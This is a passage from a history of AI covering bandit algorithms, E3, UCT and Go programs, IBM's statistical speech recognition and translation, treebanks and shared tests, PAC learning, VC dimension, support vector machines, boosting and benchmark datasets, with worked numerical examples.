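where x̄ᵢ is the machine's average payoff so far, nᵢ is the number of times the gambler has pulled it, and n is the total number of pulls. "UCB" stands for upper confidence bound, because the true average is very unlikely to be higher than this number.

Suppose machine A has paid 0.6 on average in 80 pulls, and machine B has paid 0.5 in 20. The bonus is 0.34 for A and 0.68 for B, so the totals are 0.94 and 1.18, and the gambler pulls B. Either B turns out to be good, or its bonus shrinks and the gambler goes back to A. Sutton's Dyna program had also added a bonus for actions it had not tried recently, but UCB1's bonus came with a guarantee. If Δᵢ is the difference between the best machine's true average and machine i's, then

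regret ≤ 8 Σ (ln n)/Δᵢ + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δᵢ

where the sums run over the machines that are not the best. The main term follows from a short argument. A standard inequality shows that an average based on nᵢ pulls differs from the truth by more than the bonus with a probability of at most about 1/n⁴ in each direction. Leaving aside such rare errors, the gambler chooses a worse machine only while twice its bonus is larger than Δᵢ, which means for at most 8 ln n/Δᵢ² pulls. Each of these costs Δᵢ.

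If two machines pay out 60% and 50% of the time, the regret after a million pulls is at most about 1,100, compared with 100,000 from always choosing the worse machine. After 10,000 pulls the bound is about 740 and the worst possible regret is only 1,000, so the bound guarantees little at first.

### E3

In a problem with many states, a learner may need a long series of correct actions to reach anything new. For example, a lock with two buttons might open only after 20 correct presses in a row and reset after any mistake. Opening it by pressing at random takes about two million presses on average, while someone who remembers what each button did at each stage needs at most 230.

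In 1998, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh presented E3 ("explicit explore or exploit"), an algorithm that explores systematically even when the results of actions are uncertain. E3 counts a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough to estimate the probabilities well. In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least. In a known state, it computes two policies from its estimates. One collects as much reward as possible without leaving the known states, and the other has the best chance of reaching an unknown state soon.

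If the first policy is nearly as good as the best possible one, E3 follows it. Otherwise, the best policy's extra reward must come from passing through unknown states, so the second policy has a reasonable chance of reaching one. Each such visit brings a state closer to being known, and the number of states is finite, so E3 eventually no longer needs to explore.

Kearns and Singh proved that, with high probability, E3 comes close to the best achievable reward after a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states and actions, the time the policy takes to approach its long-run reward, and the accuracy required. The original proof for Q-learning guaranteed success only after unlimited experience. The polynomial is too large for direct practical use, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. In 1999 Kearns and Daphne Koller extended the result to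 factored MDPs, where the number of steps depends on the size of the network instead of the number of states. Their version needs a planner that can solve factored MDPs well, which again raises the difficulties of abstraction and decomposition.

### UCT and the game of Go

A program with a good simulator doesn't have to learn about every state if it only needs to choose its next action. Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng showed in 1999 that such a program can build a tree of simulated futures whose size does not depend on the number of states. But the tree grows exponentially with its depth. With ten actions and five samples of each, looking six steps ahead takes about 16 billion samples, most of them for bad actions.

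In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári avoided much of this waste by treating every position in the tree as a bandit problem, with the possible moves as its machines. Their method, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), is usually run in games as follows:

1. Starting from the current position, the program picks each move with a version of UCB1 until it leaves the part of the tree it has stored.
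2. It adds the new position to the tree.
3. It plays the rest of the game with random moves.
4. It adds the result to the average of every move it chose along the way.

On the opponent's turns, the program picks the moves that have worked best for the opponent. Promising lines therefore get most of the simulations, and the tree grows deeper along them.

UCB1's proof does not apply directly, because a move's average payoff changes as the program finds better replies deeper in the tree. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the chance of choosing a wrong move still falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. In 2007 Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos showed that this can take an extremely long time. A move that looks bad gets only about ln n of n simulations. If a winning line starts with three such moves in a row, then ignoring constants, about 14 of a million simulations reach the first,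 about 3 reach the second and about 1 reaches the third.

The method suited Go, where each position offers many moves and nobody had found a good formula for evaluating positions. Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone won the tournament on the small 9-by-9 board at the 2006 Computer Olympiad. It also used random games and a growing tree, but it had a different rule for choosing moves. Sylvain Gelly, Yizao Wang, Munos and Olivier Teytaud then wrote MoGo, the first Go program to use UCT. From August 2006 it ranked first on the main internet server for 9-by-9 games between programs.

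MoGo's strength came partly from UCT and partly from how it chose moves in its simulated games. When those moves were random, MoGo won about 40% of its 9-by-9 games against GNU Go, a conventional program that relied on hand-written Go knowledge. When the simulated players followed a few simple patterns, such as answering a threat to capture a stone, it won about 80%. On the full 19-by-19 board, MoGo in 2006 was still far weaker than strong amateur players. AlphaGo later beat the best professionals on that board by combining a related tree search with neural networks.

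## Statistical methods in speech and language, 1976 to 2003

Speech recognition also involves a hidden state, because a computer receives sounds and has to infer the words. A group at IBM treated this as a problem in probability from the early 1970s, long before most AI researchers took probability seriously. The approach later spread to translation and grammar, and by about 2000 nearly all research on processing language by computer was statistical.

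### Speech research after Pierce and Chomsky

Frederick Jelinek, who led the IBM group, came from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalled that IBM took up speech recognition because it feared that customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and speech recognition seemed likely to use a great deal of it.

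IBM had few competitors. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010) describes how John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, had halted most American work on general speech recognition with a letter to a journal in 1969. Pierce argued that a machine that could type whatever people said would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. He also complained that researchers built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways and from which nobody learned anything.

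Linguists had a separate objection to statistics. In 1957 Noam Chomsky pointed out that both "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order had probably never occurred in English. He argued that a statistical model would therefore reject both equally, although only the first is grammatical. By 1969 he was calling the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless" notion (quoted in Ney, 2012, *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*).

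Noam Chomsky's 1957 argument against statistical models of grammar works only if a model gives the same probability to every sentence it has never seen. In 2000 Fernando Pereira tested Chomsky's two example sentences, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", with a simple statistical model trained on newspaper text. The model gave the grammatical one a probability about 200,000 times higher.

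### The noisy channel

Jelinek's group treated the speaker's words as a message that a noisy channel had turned into sound. Given the sound A, the program looks for the word sequence W with the highest probability P(W|A). By Bayes' rule, this is the W that maximises

P(A|W) × P(W)

because P(A) is the same for every candidate. The first factor, the acoustic model, measures how well the words explain the sound. The second, the language model, measures how likely anyone is to say them. Suppose a recording fits "an ice man" twice as well as "a nice man", but people say "a nice man" 100 times as often. The product is then 50 times higher for "a nice man".

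The group expected its language model to need English grammar. One of its linguists, Stan Petrick, promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did. The group instead used trigrams, sequences of three words, to predict each word from the two before it. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion trigrams, so even 100 million words of text contain fewer than one in a thousand of them. If the program gave the rest a probability of zero, it would make an error whenever someone used one.

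The solution was to mix three estimates:

P(third word | first two) = λ₃f₃ + λ₂f₂ + λ₁f₁

Here f₃ is how often the word follows the previous two in the training text, f₂ how often it follows the previous one, and f₁ how often it occurs at all. The weights add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the text never contains "ship new parts". If "parts" makes up 1% of the words after "new" and 0.1% of all words, its probability after "ship new" is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0031.

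### Hidden Markov models

The acoustic model was a hidden Markov model, which is a POMDP without actions or rewards. It moves through a series of hidden states and produces observable symbols. IBM's program turned each hundredth of a second of sound into one of 200 symbols. Each word had its own model, whose states roughly followed its sounds. The model could stay in a state for several symbols, because people speak at different speeds.

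To estimate the probabilities, the program needs to know which state produced which symbol, but a recording doesn't show where one sound ends and the next begins. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with a guess and improves it. Suppose a word has two states, and a recording gives the symbols x, x, y. The first state produced either one symbol or two, and both are equally likely in advance. The first guess is that the first state produces x 60% of the time and y 40%, and the second state the reverse:

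| Symbols from the first state | Symbols from the second state | Fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x, y | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.144 | 40% |
| x, x | y | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 | 60% |

The program now counts the middle x as 0.6 of a symbol from the first state and 0.4 of a symbol from the second. By this count, the second state produced 1.4 symbols, one of them a y, so its probability of producing y rises from 60% to 1/1.4, or 71%. The first state produced only x, so its probability of producing x rises to 100%. With these numbers, the probability that the first state produced both x's rises from 60% to 78%, and the program repeats the process.

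Each round makes the recordings at least as probable as before, although a bad first guess can lead to a poor final answer. Leonard Baum and colleagues had developed the method for hidden Markov models by 1970. Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin published the general version in 1977.

To recognise a sentence, the program used the Viterbi algorithm, a form of dynamic programming that finds the best path to each state from the best paths to the states before it.

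In the late 1970s the group set out to recognise sentences from IBM's office correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Speakers had to pause between words, and the system needed training for each speaker. It worked by 1984. Jelinek recalled that it ran in essentially real time, as the group had promised management, whereas Haigh wrote in Communications of the ACM that a mainframe worked overnight on each sentence. Haigh also notes that IBM did not regard the group's work as AI.

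### Translation from the Canadian parliament

In 1987 the group applied the same formula to translation. The program treats a French sentence F as if the speaker had been thinking in English, and searches for the English sentence E that maximises P(F|E) × P(E). P(E) again comes from a language model. The group estimated P(F|E) from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages.

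The proceedings show which sentences correspond but not which words, so the program used EM again. If it has only two pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the car" with "la voiture", and starts by treating every word match as equally likely, it splits the counts for "the" among three French words and the counts for "house" between two. After one round, the probability that "maison" came from "house" rather than "the" therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

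In 1988, an anonymous reviewer for COLING, a leading computational linguistics conference, recommended rejecting the IBM group's work. The reviewer wrote that researchers had recognised by 1950 that the statistical approach was mistaken, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." The conference still published a paper by the group that year. Whitecomb (1992) recalls in *Statistical Methods Gaining Ground* that the IBM speaker there apologised at length for using no linguistics.

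Four years later, at a conference in Montreal, Jelinek's colleague Robert Mercer predicted that rule-based translation would be "on the scrapheap" within five years. He also quoted Jelinek as saying, "Every time I fire a linguist, my performance goes up." Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon replied that speech recognition itself was hardly a success yet. Martin Kay of Xerox pointed out that words far apart in a written text can depend on each other, which had apparently not mattered for speech.

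The results did not yet justify Mercer's confidence. In the group's first published test, on 73 sentences with a small vocabulary, 48% of the translations were acceptable. Wilks (1993), in *Corpora and Machine Translation*, put the limit of the purely statistical system at about 40% and reported that a ten-word sentence took an hour to translate. In tests by the US defence research agency DARPA, IBM's system did well but was clearly worse and less consistent than SYSTRAN, an older system built on hand-written rules and dictionaries.

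Wilks also accused IBM of making "stone soup", because it had started adding word endings, word senses and other linguistic information to its statistics. In the folk tale, a traveller claims to make soup from a stone while the villagers supply the real ingredients. Wilks doubted that statistics alone could ever handle a sentence such as "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall". A translator into French has to know that the women fell, because "several" may need a feminine form. He added that few pairs of languages had a record like the Canadian one.

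Wilks was right about the 1993 system, but statistical methods kept improving. By 2003 researchers were translating short phrases instead of single words, which captured much of the local context that the first models missed. Mercer was right about where the field was heading, but the change came later than he predicted, since Google relied on SYSTRAN for most languages until 2007.

### Shared tests

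In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA and adopted a practice that Jelinek's group already used internally. Every team received the same training data and ran its system on the same unseen test data, and DARPA compared the results using a single automatic scoring rule. For speech, the usual score was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says "the ship left port at noon" and the system outputs "the ship left sport noon", the output has one wrong word and one missing word out of six spoken, an error rate of 33%.

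According to Liberman, DARPA first wanted to persuade sceptics that it was not funding the kind of work Pierce had attacked. Some researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But the tests let new groups join easily, because they supplied a clear task and the data. They also gave DARPA evidence of steady progress, which justified decades of funding before there was a major product. The agency extended the method to translation, extracting facts from news reports, and answering spoken questions about flights.

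Researchers needed common data to run shared tests, and this data was expensive. Jelinek wanted large data collections that no company owned, because owners of texts would charge IBM too much. His talks with DARPA and the University of Pennsylvania led to the creation of the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes such collections.

### The Penn Treebank

Jelinek's group was "sure" that a grammatical model would beat trigrams, but wanted to learn the grammar from examples. In 1987 it commissioned a treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked, from the University of Lancaster. Jelinek preferred ordinary native speakers to linguists as annotators, and quantity to perfect accuracy, because he expected the errors to cancel out.

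The Penn Treebank, which Mitchell Marcus and colleagues built at the University of Pennsylvania between 1989 and 1992, became the standard treebank. It contained about 4.5 million words of American English labelled with parts of speech, and over half of the text also had its phrases marked. Programs produced the first version of the labels, and people corrected them.

With a treebank, a program could estimate the probability of a grammatical rule by counting. If 300 of 1,000 verb phrases consisted of a verb and a noun phrase, that rule got a probability of 0.3. For each possible structure of a new sentence, the program multiplied the probabilities of the rules used, then picked the structure with the highest product. Better programs also counted particular words. In "ate the pizza with a fork", the word "fork" suggests that "with a fork" belongs to "ate", whereas "with olives" would belong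 to "pizza".

Researchers scored these programs by comparing the phrases each program found with those in the treebank. On the standard test section, David Magerman's program, which grew out of the IBM work, got about 84% right in 1995. Michael Collins's program reached about 88% in 1997, and Eugene Charniak's reached nearly 90% in 2000. Charniak had begun as a symbolic researcher. When he received a lifetime award in 2011, he said that he and many others had taken a "false track" in believing that the mathematics of language was logic, according to Brown University's *Charniak gets lifetime award* (2011).

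### Counting the papers

The field changed quickly in the 1990s. Julia Hirschberg of AT&T counted papers at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and found that about 13% used collections of text as data in 1990 and 64% in 1997. In *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Liberman (2021) recall very few statistical papers at ACL conferences in 1990 and very few non-statistical ones a decade later.

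In *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* (2008), Hall, Jurafsky and Manning analysed about 12,500 papers from the field's main conferences and journal. A topic model assumes that each paper mixes several topics and that each topic has its own typical words. The program finds topics from words that tend to occur together, and people then name the topics. One topic included "model", "word", "probability" and "data". Hall and his co-authors measured a topic's strength in a year by averaging its share of each paper from that year.

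The share of probabilistic models began to rise around 1988. Nine of the ten papers from that year that best fitted the new statistical topics appeared at conferences, but only one of those nine appeared at the ACL's own annual meeting. Six of the ten dealt with speech or had authors who had published on it before. This supports Brill and Mooney's view that statistical methods reached language research largely through speech recognition. Work on meaning declined steeply from 1978 until about 2001.

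In 2012 Jurafsky and two other Stanford researchers tracked authors rather than words. They assigned papers from 1980 to 2008 to 73 topics, counted how many authors worked on each pair of topics in each year, and grouped years with similar patterns. The years 1989 to 1994 formed one clear period, which coincided with a series of DARPA workshops and tests. More authors kept publishing in the field during those years, and many later moved from the test tasks to probabilistic methods.

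The government tests probably sped up a shift to probabilistic methods that had begun without them, since probabilistic papers were already increasing in 1988. The researchers concluded that the tests had transformed the field and that a large share of the speech researchers they attracted had stayed, but their own figures support a weaker claim. Of the 50 most productive authors who first appeared in 1989, 25 worked on speech, and 16 of those 25 stopped publishing in the field once the tests ended. The archive also includes the DARPA workshops' own papers, which alone produce a spike in speech research from 1989 to 1994.

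### Prediction and understanding

Many linguists were not persuaded by better scores. In 2011 Chomsky said that statistical work on language had introduced a new notion of success, "approximating unanalyzed data". On this view, a program that predicts the next word well may explain nothing about why people can say some sentences and not others. Peter Norvig of Google quotes Chomsky's remarks in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* and replies that engineering success does not prove a scientific theory but is evidence that a model is at least partly right.

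Kenneth Church became a leader of the statistical movement and later criticised it. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s, he had quoted a professor's advice to Liberman: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, Church (2011) wrote that his generation had only wanted "a seat at the table" but had left little room for anything else. He argued that they had worked on the easier problems, and that students no longer learned the objections they would need when those problems ran out.

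One objection to trigram models concerns words that depend on each other over a distance. In "The keys to the old cabinet are missing", the verb is plural because of "keys", but a trigram model predicts the verb from only the two words before it, "old cabinet". Chomsky had proved that no model with a fixed, finite memory can handle sentences nested inside one another to any depth. Church conceded that real texts rarely nest sentences more than two or three levels deep, and that attempts to handle rare long-distance cases had usually caused errors in more sentences than they corrected.

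Another example came from customer comments that AT&T had collected. An insulting term such as "Mickey Mouse" was good news for AT&T if it described a competitor and bad news if it described AT&T. A method that gives each word a fixed weight and adds them up cannot represent this, because the sign of one word's weight would have to depend on another word.

Church suggested that the field might return to rules and logic in the 2010s. Ten years later, he and Liberman acknowledged that researchers had turned to neural networks instead.

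The shared tests also attracted criticism. Jack Godfrey, who worked on speech data, noticed that systems did much worse on sponsors' real tasks than on the standard tests. Church and Kordoni argue in *Emerging Trends* that chasing the top score discourages work with linguists and psychologists. Liberman defends the tests, arguing that they allowed many small improvements to add up over decades, until speech recognition and translation were good enough for many uses without any single breakthrough. He also thought the resulting tools would let linguists study speech and text on a scale never possible before.

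## Learning theory and statistical machine learning, 1984 to 2005

Machine learning, the study of programs that improve with experience, also became statistical, but it started much closer to symbolic AI than speech recognition did. In the early 1980s most of its researchers wanted programs to learn symbolic rules, often in ways that resembled human learning. In 1970 Patrick Winston of MIT had written a program that learned what an arch is from descriptions of toy blocks. A teacher showed it arches and "near misses", such as two upright blocks with nothing across the top, and the program revised its description of an arch after each example.

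Tom Mitchell's version space method was more systematic, because it kept track of every rule that fitted the examples so far. Suppose each object has a size, a colour and a shape, and a rule may require a particular value for each of these or ignore it. If a small red square is a positive example, eight rules remain possible. If a small blue square is a negative example, the rule must require red, which leaves four. If a large red circle is positive, the only rule left is one that requires red and ignores size and shape.

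Nobody could say in general how many examples such a program needed. In *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, Kearns, Li and colleagues complained that researchers usually gave samples of a learning algorithm's performance without precisely defining success, which made algorithms hard to compare. Existing formal theories set no limit on how long a program could take to reach the right rule.

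### Probably approximately correct

In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed a definition of learnability that limited the learner's computing time and allowed small errors. He still worked with logical rules, and argued that true-or-false variables were a reasonable start because the expert systems DENDRAL and MYCIN used little more.

In the version that became standard, an algorithm receives random examples and outputs a hypothesis. The hypothesis's error is the probability that it misclassifies a new example from the same source. The algorithm learns a class of concepts if, for every concept in the class and every distribution of examples, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Its running time may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. Researchers called this "probably approximately correct"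 (PAC) learning.

Kearns and colleagues explain the two allowances with a program that learns to recognise lions. It starts with every possible condition, such as "large", "not large" and "has claws", and crosses out any condition that a lion in the sample fails to meet. If very small lions are rare, the program may wrongly keep "large", but it will misclassify few animals, which ε allows. If all the lions in the sample happen to be able to walk on two legs, the rule may be badly wrong, but δ limits the chance of drawing such a sample.

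A short calculation gives the number of examples needed. A hypothesis with an error above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). If there are |H| hypotheses, the chance that any bad one fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

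Any hypothesis that fits this many examples is then probably approximately correct.

A conjunction over ten true-or-false variables can require each variable to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 hypotheses. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the lecture slides *Computational Learning Theory* give a bound of 10 × (10.99 + 3.00), or 140 examples. With twenty variables, the bound rises only to 250, although the number of possible objects rises from 1,024 to over a million.

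If the program can consider every possible way of classifying the 1,024 objects, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ hypotheses and the bound is 7,128 examples, about seven times the number of objects. A program can therefore generalise from few examples only if something restricts the hypotheses it considers.

The bound does not cover the time it takes to find a hypothesis that fits. Haussler proved in *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains* that, even for scenes of only two objects, deciding whether any conjunctive rule fits the examples is NP-complete, so Mitchell's method was unlikely to run efficiently on such problems. Valiant pointed out more generally that if secure ciphers exist, some simple functions are not learnable. A secure cipher's encoding function is easy to compute, but nobody can work it out in a reasonable time from examples of its inputs and outputs.

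### The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension

A rule such as "weight between a and b" has infinitely many versions, which makes ln|H| infinite. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, working on pattern recognition in Moscow, had solved this problem by 1971. They replaced the number of hypotheses with the number of ways those hypotheses can label a given set of points. A hundred points on a line have 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, but intervals can produce only 5,051 of them, because the positive points must be next to each other.

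A class of hypotheses shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Intervals on a line can shatter two points but not three, since no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2. The VC dimension is 3 for straight lines that divide the plane and 4 for upright rectangles in the plane. It is infinite for convex polygons, because a polygon can pick out any subset of any number of points on a circle.

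In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, joined this theory to Valiant's. Leaving computing time aside, they proved that a class is learnable from a number of examples that does not depend on the distribution if and only if its VC dimension d is finite. Any method that fits the data then works with this many examples:

m = the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε)

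One concept to be learned was a man of "medium build", defined as a range of weights and a range of heights. The program draws the smallest rectangle around the positive examples. With ε = 0.1 (the allowed error) and δ = 0.05 (the allowed probability of exceeding that error), the general formula gives a sample size of about 2,250 examples.

A direct argument shows that far fewer examples are enough. The program's rectangle lies inside the true one, so all its errors fall in four strips along the edges. If a strip of probability ε/4 along each edge contains at least one example, the total error is at most ε. The chance that m examples miss at least one of these strips is at most 4e^(−εm/4), so 176 examples are enough. The general theory shows which classes are learnable, but it can overstate the number of examples needed by a factor of ten or more.

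### Support vector machines

Vapnik moved to Bell Laboratories around 1990, where he and his colleagues turned an idea from his Moscow work into one of the most popular learning methods of the decade. When many lines can separate two classes of points, the method chooses the one with the widest margin, which is the empty strip between the classes.

Let yᵢ be 1 or −1 according to the class of example xᵢ. The program finds weights w and a constant b that

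minimise w·w, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i

The width of the margin is 2/|w|, so the smallest weights give the widest margin. Suppose a negative example lies at 1 on a number line and two positive examples lie at 3 and 6. The solution is w = 1 and b = −2, which puts the boundary at 2 and makes the margin 2 units wide. Moving the last point from 6 to 10 doesn't change the solution, because it depends only on the points at the edge of the margin, which are called support vectors.

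This is a quadratic programme, a type of problem operations researchers had studied since the 1950s. It is convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is also the best one overall, which is not guaranteed when training a neural network.

Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the method to classes that overlap. Finding the boundary with the fewest errors is NP-complete, so they penalised how far each example falls on the wrong side of its margin. In the form that became standard, the program

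minimises ½ w·w + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The number C sets the price of a violation relative to a narrower margin, and the problem remains convex.

Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vapnik had published a method for producing curved boundaries in 1992. A straight boundary in a space of products of the original variables is a curved boundary in the original space, but there may be far too many products to list. The solution uses the examples only through their dot products in the new space, which a function called a kernel can compute from the original variables. For example, two variables can give the features x₁², x₂² and √2x₁x₂. The points (1, 2) and (3, 1) then become (1, 4, 2√2) and (9, 1, 3√2), whose dot product is 9 + 4 + 12 = 25. The kernel (x·z)² gives the same answer from the original points, because (3 + 2)² = 25.

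Cortes and Vapnik tested polynomial kernels on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, with 7,300 training images of 256 pixels each and 2,000 test images:

| Degree | Dimensions | Average support vectors per digit | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 200 | 12.0% |
| 2 | about 33,000 | 127 | 4.7% |
| 4 | about 10⁹ | 165 | 4.3% |
| 7 | about 10¹⁶ | 190 | 4.3% |

A neural network designed for the task had an error of 5.1%, decision trees 16–17% and people 2.5%.

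The VC dimension of all linear boundaries is one more than the number of dimensions, so it cannot explain these results. Even for the 256 original pixels, the formula of Blumer and colleagues requires over 144,000 examples to guarantee an error of at most 10%. Vapnik's explanation was that wide margins leave fewer possible labellings. If all the points lie within a distance R of the centre and the boundary stays at least ρ from each of them, the VC dimension is at most about R²/ρ², however many dimensions there are. But the program calculates the margin from the data, while the original theory requires a class of hypotheses fixed in advance. In 1998 John Shawe-Taylor and colleagues published a proof that dealt with this difficulty.

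Another bound came much closer to the measured errors. Leaving out one example that is not a support vector and retraining produces the same boundary, which still classifies that example correctly. The expected error is therefore at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of examples. For the postal digits, this bound was at most 3% for each single-digit classifier, and the actual error was at most 1.5%. The number of support vectors needed depends on the data, and the bound does not explain why so few were enough.

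By 1998 researchers had also applied the method to detecting faces, identifying speakers and sorting texts by topic, according to a tutorial by Burges.

### Boosting

Boosting began as a question within Valiant's theory. Michael Kearns and Valiant asked in 1989 whether a method that does only slightly better than guessing can always be turned into one with arbitrarily small error. Robert Schapire proved a year later that it can, as Hsu recounts in *Boosting* (2020).

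Schapire's construction trains three rules and takes their majority vote. It trains the first normally, the second on a mixture of examples, half of which the first got wrong, and the third on examples where the first two disagree. If each rule has an error of at most ε on its own examples, the vote has an error of at most 3ε² − 2ε³. An error of 30% therefore falls to at most 21.6%, and applying the construction to its own results lowers this limit to about 12% and then to about 4%.

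In 1995 Yoav Freund and Schapire introduced a simpler method, AdaBoost, which gives every training example a weight and repeats these steps:

1. Train a rule on the weighted examples and measure its weighted error εₜ.
2. Give the rule a vote of αₜ = ½ ln((1 − εₜ)/εₜ).
3. Multiply the weight of each misclassified example by e^αₜ and of each correctly classified one by e^(−αₜ), then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

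If a rule gets three of ten equally weighted examples wrong, its error is 0.3 and its vote is 0.42. Each misclassified example then gets a weight of 1/6 and each of the others 1/14, so the two groups have equal total weight. On the new weights the rule is no better than a coin toss, so the next rule must classify the examples differently to do better than chance.

Freund and Schapire proved that after T rounds

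training error ≤ Π 2√(εₜ(1 − εₜ))

If every rule has a weighted error of 40%, each round multiplies the bound by 0.98. With 1,000 examples, the bound falls below 1/1,000 after 339 rounds, so the combined vote must classify every example correctly. This requires finding a rule with a weighted error of 40% or less in every round, even when the weights are concentrated on the hardest examples.

### After the training error reaches zero

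The first analysis of AdaBoost's performance on new data used the VC dimension of the combined vote, which grows with the number of rules. This analysis implied that after too many rounds the program would overfit, fitting accidents of the training data and doing worse on new examples. Experiments often showed the opposite. Schapire, Freund, Peter Bartlett and Wee Sun Lee reported in 1998 that on a set of printed letters, boosted decision trees had no training errors after five rounds and a test error of 8.4%. After 1,000 rounds, the test error had fallen to 3.1%.

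They explained this with margins again. An example's margin is the share of votes for the right answer minus the largest share for any wrong one. Votes of 60% to 40% and 90% to 10% for the right answer both classify an example correctly, but the margins are 0.2 and 0.8. AdaBoost kept increasing the small margins after the training error had reached zero. Their new bound depended on these margins and not on the number of rounds, but it was far too loose to predict actual error rates.

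The statistician Leo Breiman tested the explanation by designing a method that made the smallest margin larger than AdaBoost did. According to the margin theory as Breiman read it, this should have reduced test errors, but they generally increased. Lev Reyzin and Schapire found in 2006 that Breiman's method had also produced deeper trees. When they used very simple rules of equal complexity, the method still did worse. Its smallest margin was larger, but its margins on most examples were smaller. This left the margins as a whole, rather than the smallest margin alone, as a plausible explanation.

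Boosting could still overfit when training data contained errors. Thomas Dietterich deliberately mislabelled some training examples and found that AdaBoost did badly, because it kept raising the weights of those examples. In 2000 Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani showed that AdaBoost adds one rule at a time to reduce the average of e^(−yF(x)), where F(x) is the total vote and y is the correct answer, 1 or −1. This statistical account related boosting to logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities. Researchers could use the account to design variants, but it did not settle why AdaBoost so often resisted overfitting.

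### Common data and fair tests

Machine learning researchers had meanwhile changed how they judged algorithms. In 1987 David Aha, a graduate student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), set up an electronic archive of datasets that anyone could download. Researchers could now compare several algorithms on a dozen problems from medicine, botany or credit scoring. In *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) call the use of datasets as benchmarks an innovation of the 1980s and say the field's practice otherwise still resembles the pattern classification of the 1960s.

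Many UCI datasets had only a few hundred examples, too few to set many aside for testing. Researchers therefore used cross-validation, in which they divided the data into, say, ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. The archive made it easy to compare methods, but many of its problems were too simple to distinguish good methods from crude ones. Robert Holte found in 1993 that on most of 16 common datasets, rules that used a single variable were nearly as accurate as full decision trees.

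Small differences also needed significance tests. Suppose two programs make 110 and 90 errors on the same 10,000 images, and both fail on 60 of those images. One program then fails alone on 50 images and the other on 30. If the programs were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 5% of the time. If each program had been tested on different images, chance could easily explain the gap between 110 and 90. In 1998 Dietterich showed that a popular procedure often found differences that did not exist. The procedure split the data at random many times and applied a t-test to the results, and it went wrong because the training sets overlapped.

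The theory and the tests both assumed that training and test data came from the same source. The US standards institute NIST held a digit-recognition contest in which they did not. Census workers had written the training digits and uncooperative high school students the test digits. Programs with errors below 1% on held-out training data did much worse in the contest. Researchers at Bell Laboratories mixed the two collections to make a fairer benchmark, MNIST. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, used it in 1995 to compare their laboratory's methods:

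| Method | Test error | Training time (days) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 8.4% | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| Nearest neighbours | 2.4% | 0 | 12 |
| Ordinary neural network | 1.6% | 7 | 0.49 |
| Support vector machine | 1.1% | 10 | 11 |
| LeNet 4 | 1.1% | 14 | 0.068 |
| LeNet 5 | 0.9% | 20 | 0.24 |
| Three boosted copies of LeNet 4 | 0.7% | 35 | 0.21 |

The LeNets were convolutional networks, which apply the same small feature detectors across an image. The uncertainty in each error rate was about 0.1 percentage points, so several methods were practically tied. LeNet 5 and the boosted networks also trained on artificially distorted digits, so boosting alone does not explain the best result.

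The support vector machine's result was remarkable because the method had no information about which pixels were next to each other. It would have done equally well if someone had scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. But it took two seconds to classify a digit, while LeNet 4 took 0.03 seconds.

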